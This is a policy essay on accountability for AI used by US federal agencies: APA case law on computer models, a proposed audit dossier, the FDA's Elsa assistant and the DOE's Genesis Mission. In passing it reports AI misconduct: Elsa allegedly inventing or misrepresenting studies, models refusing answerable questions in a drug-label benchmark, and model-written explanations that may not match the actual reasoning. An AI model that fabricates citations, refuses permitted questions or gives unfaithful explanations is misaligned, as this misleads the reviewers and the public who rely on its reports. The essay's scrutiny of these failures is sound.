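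In the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025), NOAA promised to publish influential science with the associated models and code, and said its offices would keep inventories of such science. NOAA warned that the work would take a lot of staff time and that some laws, including those on privacy and fisheries, limit what it can release. It added that the order's call for reproducible science does not suit all of its research, because nobody can repeat a natural event on demand.

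NOAA has published the weights and training scripts behind its AI forecasts, although the order does not clearly require agencies to disclose that much. NOAA already had open-science rules, so it might have published this material without the order.

EPA's commitments are vaguer. EPA writes in its first progress report, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), that it "strives to provide" the data, code and models people need to reproduce its analyses. The agency also has a searchable public list of models and tools from its research.

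The next report, EPA's second *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), lists 11 activities between August 2025 and January 2026. They include renewing the charters of three advisory committees and starting a pilot project that uses satellite data and AI to track farming practices around Chesapeake Bay. None of the 11 is the release of a model or its code, but EPA left out continuing work, such as developing staff training and ways to measure its progress.

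That report also gives "prioritizing scientific literature" as an example of how EPA uses AI. A chemical assessment could easily count as influential science, and software that chose which studies the assessment's authors read would have helped produce it. So EPA should arguably publish that software if it has a copy. But PEER cannot sue under the order, so it has to rely on its records request.

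The order alarmed many scientists for a different reason, fearing as they did that political appointees would use the language of rigour to suppress findings they disliked. *White House issues guidance on controversial ‘Gold Standard Science’*, from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, lists several of these scientists' articles. The order's text gives some grounds for the fear. The appointee who handles complaints can have scientific information corrected and refer staff for discipline. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to. NOAA's plan likewise puts the whole effort under a "politically appointed" policy team.

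The order does tell agencies to protect dissenting scientific opinions, and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, has defended it as a way to base policy on sound science. But even an appointee with no political motive would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether their own agency had wrongly withheld a model.

### How courts review computer models

Outsiders have more power when an agency makes a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept comments on it and explain the final version. Judges must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". As Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, courts have concluded that an agency must disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposed rule. An agency that used a computer model must also explain the model's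 assumptions and methodology.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., developed these duties over several decades. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement companies challenged EPA's limits on emissions from new plants. EPA had based the limits on tests at existing plants but did not give the companies the details in time for them to comment. The court sent the limits back to the agency.

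*McLouth Steel Products Corp. v. Thomas* (1988) concerned a steelmaker that wanted EPA to stop classifying its sludge as hazardous. EPA evaluated the request using a model of how contaminants would spread through groundwater. The court held that EPA had treated the model as a binding rule, so it should first have given the public a proper opportunity to comment on it.

In *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2007), truckers' and safety groups challenged a rule that let truckers drive 11 hours a day instead of 10. The agency had justified the change partly with a model of crash risk, but did not disclose the model's method in time for public comment. The court struck down the 11-hour limit, faulting the agency both for this and for failing to explain important parts of the method.

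Judges are much more reluctant to question the science itself. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), a case about leaks from nuclear waste in long-term storage, the Supreme Court held that courts should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges can review a model only when someone has a decision to challenge, and a weather forecast or research paper seldom provides one.

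Ascher suggests that members of the public use the comment period to ask an agency which AI product it used, what prompts staff entered, what output they got and how they checked it. Governing for Impact, where Ascher works, sent such questions to the government's personnel office about a proposed rule on civil servants. An agency probably has to respond to legal arguments for disclosure, though Ascher concedes that the APA may not require agencies to reveal every use of AI.

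### Explaining a model that nobody can follow

A judge can often assess a traditional model without understanding all of its mathematics. *Machine Rulemaking*, an unsigned 2025 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the example of a federal model that projected the decline of beluga whales in an Alaskan inlet. The court could discuss the whales' growth rate and the allowance for killer whale attacks, because each variable stood for something in the real world.

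The article contrasts this with an imaginary FDA rule. In it, a model trained on reports of side effects predicts that oral drugs with a particular kind of chemical structure and certain ingredients are very likely to harm children. FDA scientists cannot explain why this combination would be dangerous or confirm the pattern in past data. But the model has done well in tests, so the agency requires extra testing of such drugs.

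The FDA could give a court plenty of information about how it designed, trained and tested the model, and some legal scholars think this would be enough. But according to the article, even a carefully built model can produce a bad result. Amazon, for example, spent years on a model for ranking job applicants, which learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The company abandoned it because nobody could guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways.

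The law also requires agencies to consider the factors that Congress chose and to ignore those it did not intend them to use. If Congress names three factors, the FDA can train a model on data about all three, but the model might give one almost no weight or infer a forbidden fourth factor from the data. The agency could then break the law without knowing it.

This is a strong objection to relying on a general test score, but a court could ask for more specific evidence, such as how well the model predicted harm to children from drugs released after it was trained, or whether the FDA had tried to confirm the pattern in a laboratory. In another of the article's examples, financial regulators find a pattern with a model and then confirm it themselves. The model's opacity hardly matters there, for the reason Duede gave about conjectures and proofs. The hard cases are those in which people might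 die while an agency waits for confirmation.

The article recommends more public scrutiny after a rule takes effect, when some mistakes become easier to see. Such scrutiny would work better for common side effects than for rare ones, and it would work much less well for a chemical whose effects take decades to appear.

### When a model explains itself

A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but that may not solve the problem. In *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Arvind Salem warns that the reason a model gives may not be the one it used. The model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the calculation behind the answer.

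Salem compares this to pretext, in which officials give a lawful reason for a decision they made for another reason. Courts cannot read officials' minds either, so they examine the procedure and the documents. But officials swear an oath, and the law protects employees who report wrongdoing. Salem argues that these safeguards do not carry over to AI, and that agencies have to use people but can choose not to use AI.

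An agency can at least test a model's stated reasons. Suppose a model rates a solvent as low-risk and cites a rat study. Staff could remove the study and run the model again. If the rating stays the same, the study was probably not decisive, although other studies might have supported the same conclusion. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) recommends similar checks, including comparing the stated reasons with how the system behaves in similar cases.

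The agency also needs its own reasons. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency that relies on a language model must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results and why it trusts them. They quote the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which held that responsibility for a policy rests with "the agency rather than the computer". The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, proposed giving a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated plan to repeal a regulation. That seems too little time to form an independent view of a technical rule.

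In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude argue that courts should look more closely at an agency's use of AI when Congress has left the agency wide discretion, when AI does substantive work, or when the subject affects rights or safety. They worry less about tools that summarise documents or retrieve facts. That seems too lenient for scientific evidence, since EPA's screening software could change an assessment by leaving out a study.

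### What agencies can demand from a vendor

An agency can explain only what it knows about a model. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, argue in *FAR from the APA* (Notice & Comment, 2026) that federal purchasing rules keep agencies from learning enough. Their main example is SweetREX, a tool that was created by an undergraduate and runs mainly on Google's Gemini. DOGE used it to review more than a thousand sections of federal housing regulations. Staff who disagreed with a recommendation had to justify their disagreement in writing.

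Agencies usually buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers commercial products. Congress wanted the government to buy more like a business, so agencies must look for a suitable commercial product and buy it if they find one. They get roughly the same terms as other customers. An agency can ask for a model's weights, training data or audit logs, but a company that does not give these to other customers can refuse.

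Under President Biden, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in a memorandum to require documentation for some AI products. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum with M-25-22, which concentrates on privacy, the use of government data and buying American AI. Both memoranda bind only agencies, so they affect a vendor only if an agency writes their requirements into its contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a contract clause that would bind companies directly. The technology industry objected that the clause threatened companies' intellectual property.

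Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead when AI will inform important decisions. Part 15 lets agencies negotiate individual terms, including access to information about the model's training. This would take longer, and a company with plenty of other customers could still refuse.

Goodwin and Salem go too far, though, when they conclude that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12 and also comply with the APA. The decisions on computer models require agencies to explain assumptions and methods, which does not necessarily require a full account of the training data. An agency can also run its own tests on a rented model. Some agencies can avoid the problem by fine-tuning an open model themselves, as NOAA did with GraphCast.

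### What the federal AI inventories leave out

Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, and OMB combines these inventories. The 2025 inventory, last updated in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses, and Caputo reports that agencies designated 445 of them as high-impact. The stricter rules in OMB's memorandum M-25-21, such as the impact assessments PEER requested, therefore apply to only about 12% of the listed uses.

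An agency could argue that literature-screening software is not high-impact, because it only helps scientists choose what to read and is not a principal basis for any decision. M-25-21 also exempts AI in national security systems and some limited pilot projects, and it lets an agency's chief AI officer waive individual safeguards. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories. The 2020 executive order that established the inventories excluded AI research and development, so a model that a government laboratory uses only for research may never appear in one.

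Agencies may give little detail even about the AI uses they list. In its AI strategy, EPA describes one model in a single line as a way to estimate people's exposure to pollution. A reader can request records about the model, but cannot tell from that line how accurate it is or which decisions it has influenced.

### The Model and System Dossier

Nicholas Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that agencies keep a standard file on any AI system they rely on to make rules or decide individual cases. This "Model and System Dossier" would become part of the administrative record, so challengers could sue over any gaps in it. The dossier for the rented toxicity model might contain the following.

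| Part of the dossier | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Identity and role | Which chemicals the model scores, who reviews the scores and how often they overrule them |
| Data | Known sources and gaps, such as a shortage of studies on long-term exposure |
| Performance | Error rates for each class of chemical |
| Stress tests | Results for unusual chemicals, and any failures the agency could not fix |
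| Monitoring | How staff will notice a loss of accuracy and what they will do about it |
| Explanations | What reasons the system can supply and how reliable they are |
| Change log | What changed in each update, and why |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and who can approve changes |
| Vendor limits | What the company would not disclose, and why |

With such a file, an auditor could answer most of the questions in a full audit, including which version ran and who used its output. But Caputo's list does not include a working copy of the model, so a challenger might read that the error rate was 8% and have no way to check. If a company claimed the missing information was a trade secret, Caputo would let courts order its disclosure to the challenger's experts under a protective order, as happened with TrueAllele's code in a few criminal cases.

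Updating a model can change a policy in practice even if nobody edits the regulation. Caputo would therefore also require an agency to give public notice, revise the dossier and explain the likely effects whenever an update is "material". A change to the results, the factors behind them, the groups they affect or the model's basic design could make an update material. This requirement fits well with *McLouth*, in which the court treated EPA's use of a model as a rule in its own right.

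An agency would need to compare the old and new versions of the toxicity model chemical by chemical, because the overall rate can stay nearly the same while many individual results change. Suppose the old version flags 100 of 1,000 chemicals as dangerous and the new version flags 104. If the new version flags 30 chemicals that the old one cleared, and clears 26 that the old one flagged, 56 chemicals have changed category. AIM-NASH had a similar effect on which patients qualified for trials.

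Caputo also suggests comparing the network's internal activity on the same test cases before and after an update. This is less promising, because almost any retraining changes that activity and researchers cannot yet reliably tell which changes matter.

An agency that rents a model might not know when the company has updated it. The agency could ask the company to promise notice of every change, or run the same set of chemicals through the model each month and look for differences in the results.

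### Whether judges could assess an audit

Under Caputo's final proposal, "deference to audit", judges would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the required standards. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

Caputo largely accepts the objection that a judge who cannot assess a model may not be able to assess an audit of it either. Courts can confirm that an agency produced the right documents and followed the right steps, but not that the documents are accurate or the steps adequate. Auditors inside each agency would judge both, with outside checks by inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A central office would review the most important systems.

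The quality of the auditors would therefore matter a great deal. Specialists at the European Medicines Agency asked about AIM-NASH's results for stage 1 fibrosis, but a judge who saw only its overall fibrosis score would have had no reason to ask.

Judges without technical training could catch some serious problems. In the FST cases, for example, a judge could have asked whether the laboratory was using the version the validation study had tested. Judges can also ask who paid the auditor, who picked the test cases and whether the developer had seen them beforehand. They would need expert help, as the Dutch court did in the farm cases, to recognise data leakage or an unsuitable measure of error.

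A presumption in favour of audited models would also put the burden on challengers, who usually have less money and information than the agency. Defendants in DNA cases have struggled to identify specific faults even after their experts saw the code. It would be fairer to grant the presumption only when the agency releases enough test data for an outsider to recalculate the results.

Keeping auditors independent is also difficult. In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended the protection from dismissal that Congress had given the heads of some expert agencies. An auditor in the executive branch could therefore answer to the same president as the agency whose rule depends on the model. The GAO is better placed to resist presidential pressure, but it would need more technical staff.

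Caputo acknowledges that the scheme depends on the cost of oversight, and expects that cost to grow more slowly than the complexity of the systems because auditors could reuse many of their tests from one decision to the next. If it does not, the dossier will just add paperwork. European reviewers took 20 months to review AIM-NASH alone, and US agencies already report hundreds of high-impact uses of AI.

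## The FDA's Elsa assistant

The FDA released Elsa, a general-purpose writing assistant for its own staff, much faster than it qualified AIM-NASH, which scores four features of one kind of biopsy. Qualifying AIM-NASH took almost six years. The agency announced its first AI-assisted scientific review on May 8, 2025, and gave every employee access to Elsa on June 2.

Elsa runs on a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary prose. In its launch announcement, the FDA listed tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels and writing computer code. Staff were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial plans and to choose sites for inspection.

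### From Claude to Gemini

*FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns* (McKay, 2025) reports that the first version of Elsa used Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model whose training data ended in April 2024. It ran in a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for sensitive government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). In December 2025 the FDA added agents, which carry out several steps without a person directing each one. The agency said more than 70% of staff were using Elsa by then, according to *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025).

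In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS reported that the company had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was unrelated to any model's performance on drug applications. The FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), began cutting off employees' access to Claude on March 2. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an internal FDA notice that Google's Gemini would become Elsa's primary model.

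The FDA launched Elsa 4.0 on May 6, 2026. According to the FDA, it runs in Google's cloud, searches the web through a "secure web access feature," draws charts, and lets employees build their own agents. The agency also merged more than 40 systems that hold companies' applications and other submissions into one platform, HALO, and began connecting it to Elsa. Staff previously had to upload documents to each chat, but Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, said that Elsa now "sits on top of our data."

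### What employees reported in 2025

The published complaints from FDA staff about wrong answers mostly date from Elsa's first two months. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, spoke to several officials two days after the launch. Two of them had asked Elsa who ran the agency and got the name of a former commissioner, because the model's knowledge cutoff was April 2024. A reviewer who asked about uploaded test reports was happier, and found only two minor mistakes when checking the answers.

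In July 2025 CNN published more serious accounts from six current and former employees. Some found Elsa useful for meeting notes and summaries, but three said it invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Researchers call such invention hallucination. Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* adds that employees tested Elsa with simple questions, such as how many drugs of a certain class the agency had approved for children, and got confident wrong answers.

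These accounts come from a few anonymous people and concern a version that ran on a different model. HHS replied at the time that some of CNN's sources had never used the current version. The accounts show that the early Elsa could invent studies, but not how often it did, and they are weak evidence about Elsa 4.0.

Officials also made three more substantial replies in 2025. Commissioner Marty Makary told CNN that using Elsa was voluntary. Voluntary use protects an employee who distrusts the tool, but a company under review cannot choose whether its reviewer uses it. The reply is also weaker now. In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026). The other two replies were that answers drawn from document libraries are safe and that experts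 check everything.

### Answers drawn from documents

Walsh said at a conference in June 2025 that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work with documents, because it then has to cite them. According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), Walsh later clarified that without a document library Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model.

The technique behind this is retrieval-augmented generation. In its usual form it works as follows.

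1. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning.
2. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar numbers.
3. It gives those passages to the language model along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

Retrieval makes the model much less likely to cite a wholly invented study, since each citation can point to a real document. But the program may retrieve the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School warned in BioSpace's *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that retrieval might reduce hallucinations overall but "make those remaining hallucinations harder to spot."

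Some of the best evidence comes from a test that FDA scientists helped build, though the test did not include Elsa. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 17,000 questions about 700 drug labels, with a language model doing most of the drafting. One question is how taking the painkiller Zorvolex with food affects its absorption. They tested ten language models on the questions, none of them a Gemini model.

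| What the models received | Correct, answer in one section of the label | Correct, answer needs two sections |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 22% | 34% |
| The question and the whole label | 53% | 40% |
| The question and the relevant passages | 79% | 74% |

Access to documents clearly helps the models, but they still answered many questions wrong when given the whole label. They often cited passages that were plausible but incomplete, or the wrong ones. In a separate retrieval test, the best program placed only 81% of the needed passages among its top ten results for the simpler questions.

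The scores probably make the models look worse than they are. Another language model graded the answers, and some questions may be faulty, since the models missed at least a fifth of the questions even with the right passages. Some of the wrong answers were refusals. The strongest models often declined questions they could have answered, which may be why GPT-5.1 did better on two-section questions without the label (52%) than with it (46%). Newer models would presumably score higher. Still, the results don't support the claim that a system can't go wrong if it has to cite its documents.

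### How often models guess

When staff ask a question without supplying documents, it matters whether the model declines if it lacks the answer. Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test with 3,935 questions about information missing from the drug label, so the right response was to decline. The leading models declined about 99% of them, but they also refused other questions needlessly. Llama-8B, the smallest model in the test, struck the best balance between unfounded answers and needless refusals. All the models had the whole label, though, and they might guess more often without it.

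An ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure this difference. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses wrongly on the remaining 20 and the other declines to answer them, both score 80%. But a drug reviewer is usually much better off getting "I don't know" than an invented study.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the switch to Gemini made Elsa more or less likely to guess, because the FDA's announcement of Elsa 4.0 doesn't identify the model. The FDA employee NOTUS interviewed doubted that Gemini could replace Claude for analysing complex studies, but did not mention guessing.

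### Checking ten citations

The FDA relies most on its third reply, that experts verify all information before the agency publishes it or makes a decision. The FDA told McKay this in June 2025. In May 2026 it went further and said that experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation."

Suppose that Elsa drafts a long review in which 5% of the citations are false, a figure chosen only for illustration. A reviewer with limited time checks 10 of them at random. Each has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance of finding nothing wrong is

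0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

About six times in ten, the reviewer will find no false citation and may conclude that the draft is fine. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the reviewer would have to check 59 citations. If it takes 20 minutes to find each study and confirm that it supports the sentence, checking them all would take almost 20 hours.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every false citation they check. If they miss one in five, the chance of finding none rises to 0.96^10, or about 66%. Rodman told BioSpace that people tend to trust AI systems and that human review works less well than one might expect. The FDA has warned doctors about this tendency, which it calls automation bias.

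Checking citations will not reveal what a summary leaves out. Elsa's summary of a 20-page study could omit the one patient with liver failure and still contain only true sentences. The reviewer would have to read the study to notice, so the summary would save little time. Futurism reports that one employee told CNN that the constant vigilance wasted a lot of extra time. Makary, by contrast, quoted a reviewer who said that Elsa had cut a task from two or three days to six minutes. Both could be right, since agency officials estimate that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information, and checking a document is often much quicker than finding it. A reviewer could not, however, read several days' worth of studies in six minutes to check a summary of them.

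The checks also depend on having enough experts. Athni (2026) reports in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some. Athni also worries that reviewers who rely on AI summaries will gradually lose the skill to notice errors. The journalist Kelly Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

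Outsiders can do some of this checking when the references are public. In May 2025, shortly before Elsa's launch, a commission led by Kennedy published its "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. Journalists at NOTUS looked up the references and found that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist and that the report misrepresented others. Gizmodo noted in July that nobody outside the commission knew whether the commission had used Elsa. The journalists didn't need to know which tool had produced the references, or have access to it, because they could search for each title. They could not have checked a summary in an internal FDA file this way.

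### Why the AIM-NASH tests do not carry over

European regulators could test AIM-NASH because they had specified its context of use, including the scanner. Elsa has no fixed context of use. An employee may ask it to compare two labels and later to summarise deaths in a trial, and a good result on the first task is only weak evidence that it will do well on the second. Since version 4.0, employees have also been able to create new uses by building their own agents. The FDA could still test the most common tasks one by one. Rodman suggested a similar approach in 2025, using benchmarks to compare the model's work with that of human reviewers.

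Elsa's output is also harder to score. Weighted kappa works for AIM-NASH because the tool and the pathologists score on the same short numerical scale. Two good summaries of a study may share hardly any sentences, so someone has to decide which facts a summary must contain and how serious each omission is. Elsa's answers also vary. AIM-NASH is consistent when it scores the same image again, but a language model can answer the same question differently from one query to the next, as Turow (2026) notes in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, an account of an industry conference. Turow also reports a warning from Steven Musser, a senior FDA food scientist, that an AI tool may report that 100 papers describe a substance as dangerous and three describe it as safe, without considering the quality of the studies.

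The vendor can also change. AIM-NASH is locked against major changes, but Elsa's main model changed within months because of a dispute about weapons and surveillance. In *Elsa's AI Model Migration*, the lawyers Chew and Yang (2026) argue that the FDA should have retested the whole system, because the consulting firm Deloitte had designed Elsa's search system and standard instructions around Claude. Chew and Yang advise drug companies and so have a reason to stress the risks, but there is evidence to support their concern. When the State Department moved its chatbot from Claude to an older OpenAI model, the chatbot's knowledge cutoff moved back to May 2024, according to TechRadar.

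A replacement model may well be better than the old one, and an agency with a good set of stored test questions could quickly check. Reconstructing an old answer would be much harder. If a company disputes a summary that Elsa wrote using Claude, the FDA can no longer simply put the same question to the same system. Some reviews under way in March 2026 may also contain work from both models.

### What the FDA has disclosed about its tests and logs

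Officials at the May 2026 conference said the FDA tests its language models with REN Bench, an automated system that compares the models' outputs with the agency's own data. Turow's account includes no REN Bench scores, and the FDA's announcements of the first version of Elsa and of Elsa 4.0 give no error rate.

The officials did give one figure, an accuracy of 98% for AI that redacts confidential business information from documents before public release. How well this protects companies depends on what the officials counted. If the AI missed 2% of the passages it should have hidden, it would expose companies' secrets. If most of its errors were unnecessary redactions, little confidential information would leak, but the public would see less than it should.

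Other parts of HHS have disclosed slightly more. The department's inventory of AI uses includes a trial of an OpenAI research tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FedScoop reports that the entry cites an internal study in which 94% of requests produced successful, high-quality reports. The agency was assessing its own tool, but outsiders at least have a specific result to question.

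Listing a tool in the inventory does not mean that anyone tested it. Federal rules require testing before deployment for "high-impact" uses, but The Pharma Letter's *US health agency ramps up AI use as transparency gaps persist* (2026) reports that HHS classified most of its roughly 450 uses as not high-impact or downgraded them. If HHS put Elsa in either group, the rules would not require that testing.

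Sridhar Mantha, then the FDA's acting chief information officer, told the conference that staff can trace the information Elsa retrieves back to its source. Turow describes this as an audit trail, and it could show which documents the model received. Mantha did not say whether the FDA also keeps the employee's question, the full answer, the exact model version and the employee's corrections, or for how long.

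The FDA's draft guidance asks drug companies for much more when they submit a model's results as evidence.

| What the guidance asks of a company | What the FDA has made public about Elsa |
|---|---|
| Define the question and the context of use | A list of typical tasks, which employees can extend |
| Assess the risk from the model's influence and from a wrong decision | A statement that people, not AI, make the decisions |
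| Plan and carry out tests of credibility | The name of a testing system, REN Bench |
| Document the results | No error rate in either launch announcement |
| Decide whether the model is good enough for that use | Assurances that experts check the output |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the guidance doesn't cover tools that FDA staff use, and a reading aid matters less than the main evidence for a drug. The agency has also never had to publish how accurately its reviewers take notes. But a summary can strongly influence a decision if the reviewer doesn't read the original. Lisa Dwyer, a lawyer and former FDA official, told McKay that lawyers "hope and assume" the agency followed the same process for its own tools.

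### What companies want to know

One lawyer told McKay that a company could spend time and money answering an FDA objection that the software had made up. Turow reports that the agency also uses AI in connection with warning letters about drug advertising, although officials had said publicly that they did not use it for enforcement.

In *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*, Chew and Yang advise companies to ask the FDA which model it is using on their applications, and to request notice if the model changes during a review. They also suggest asking whether the FDA has validated the new model for that use, and how long it keeps the questions that staff enter. Susan Lee, another lawyer, asked how much human involvement is needed for a decision to be the agency's rather than Elsa's, which would matter if a company challenged the decision in court.

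Many of the companies' questions concern trade secrets. The FDA may not use one company's application to inform its review of another's. When companies raise this, the agency replies that Elsa does not train on their data. This is only a partial answer, because a model can read a rival's file while answering a question without training on it. Mantha also said HALO keeps data "compartmentalized and segmented by center" (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). But two companies with competing drugs usually apply to the same center, so that barrier would not separate their files. The FDA may have finer controls, and the audit trail could show whether they work, but only the agency can examine that trail. Officials said they do not share Elsa's output with outsiders unless a law explicitly allows it.

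It is also unclear who would answer these questions. Makary, Walsh and Mantha had all left by July 2026, and a former FDA official said in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) that the leadership of agency-wide AI work was uncertain. The FDA has since appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The new deputy could answer the simplest question, which model helped with a given review, without revealing trade secrets. The FDA would only have to record the model's name and version in the file each time a reviewer used it.

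## The Genesis Mission and outside auditors

While the FDA gave its staff a single AI assistant, the US Department of Energy (DOE) is building AI for whole fields of research, from fusion and particle physics to the upkeep of nuclear weapons. President Trump ordered this programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

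The programme grew quickly. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported a first $320 million in December 2025, most of it for the national laboratories. In February 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) published a list of 26 scientific challenges. By October 2026 the programme's reported total was more than $5 billion, and its first year had produced 297 projects. Twelve of the larger ones share $159 million, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.) EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports more than 5,000 proposals.

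Zhang reports that in November 2026 Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs Genesis, described his vision of an "Internet of Science" and disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that he had used the same phrase in February, when he compared Genesis to a scientific instrument, "the world's most complex and capable". Scientists normally calibrate an instrument against a known standard before they rely on it. Calibrating Genesis will be difficult because companies own part of it and some of the data for checking it are secret.

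### Who holds each part

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, describes two main kinds of AI. Agents develop hypotheses, run simulations and experiments, and manage production. DOE builds them on the best reasoning models from American companies. The laboratories also train or adapt specialised models on simulations and experimental data to make predictions in subjects such as chemistry, materials and biology.

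Suppose a laboratory wants a strong magnet that contains no rare-earth metals. An agent might use a company's model to read the literature and list candidates, a DOE materials model to rank them, and a supercomputer to simulate the best few. A robot then makes one. Testing the magnet will show whether it is weak, but not whether the agent dropped a better candidate at the start because it misread a paper. An auditor would need something from the owner of each system to find that out.

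| Part of the system | Who holds it | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model behind the agent | An AI company | Test access, facts about the training data, notice of updates |
| Specialised scientific model | A national laboratory | Weights, training data and fresh measurements |
| Data | DOE, other agencies or private partners | Permission, and for some data a security clearance |
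| Simulations and experiments | A laboratory or company | Settings and results, including the failures |

In some projects, AI will operate equipment as well as propose ideas. One of the October awards went to a group led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for a shared platform that designs particle accelerators and runs them autonomously. The National Academies committee that studied foundation models for DOE wanted to delay this kind of use. An accelerator is probably one of the safer places to start, since it has separate protection systems that shut off the beam when something goes wrong. In its one-sentence description of the project, DOE doesn't say how the laboratories will decide that the AI is ready.

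Another award went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, for a "digital twin" that will simulate its SPARC fusion device. The company presumably has commercial reasons to keep much of the machine's data confidential, even though public money is helping pay for the model.

### What the order and the fact sheet require

The order that created Genesis is most detailed about security. DOE must vet everyone who uses the platform, hold outside partners to classification and export-control rules, and set policies on trade secrets and the ownership of inventions. For documentation, DOE must choose an initial set of data and models and record where each came from. It must also report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities and results. The first report was due in November 2026, and the order does not require anyone to publish it.

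In the fact sheet, DOE promises "clear, transparent methods" for evaluation and plans open tools and benchmarks to test each model's robustness, scientific validity, safety and ability to handle new cases. A searchable repository will hold every model and agent, along with "cards" that describe them and the data. If the cards are thorough, auditors could use them to answer several of the questions in a full audit, such as which version ran and what data went into it.

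The fact sheet does not identify an independent reviewer outside the programme who would check any of this, and it does not commit DOE to publishing weights, cards or test results. The repository is "secure", so outsiders may never see the cards. An open benchmark would give them the test questions but not necessarily the scores. A company that trains its next model on text from the internet may also pick up the published questions and answers, a problem DOE could address by keeping a second set of questions secret. A short fact sheet would not cover every policy, and the laboratories may have stricter internal rules.

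Some of the programme may be more open. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the programme's home page, links to a Genesis Open Models Initiative that DOE launched in August 2026. If the initiative produces models with public weights, universities could test them as they can now test NOAA's forecasting models. Executive Order 14303 might also force DOE to disclose a model if an important policy relied on it. But the same page lists more than $800 million in commitments from outside partners, and each partner may bring models or data that it wants to protect.

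In the foreword to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026), Gil wrote that the mission's success "depends fundamentally" on the wider scientific community. University scientists would be an obvious choice to check the models, if they can get access.

### Proprietary weights and restricted data

The National Academies committee found that proprietary weights and restricted data often make rigorous checking impossible. When a company keeps a model's weights private, a national laboratory that rents the model cannot retrain it, study its internal activity or search its training data. A laboratory that trains its own model on restricted data can do all of this, but a university cannot repeat the work.

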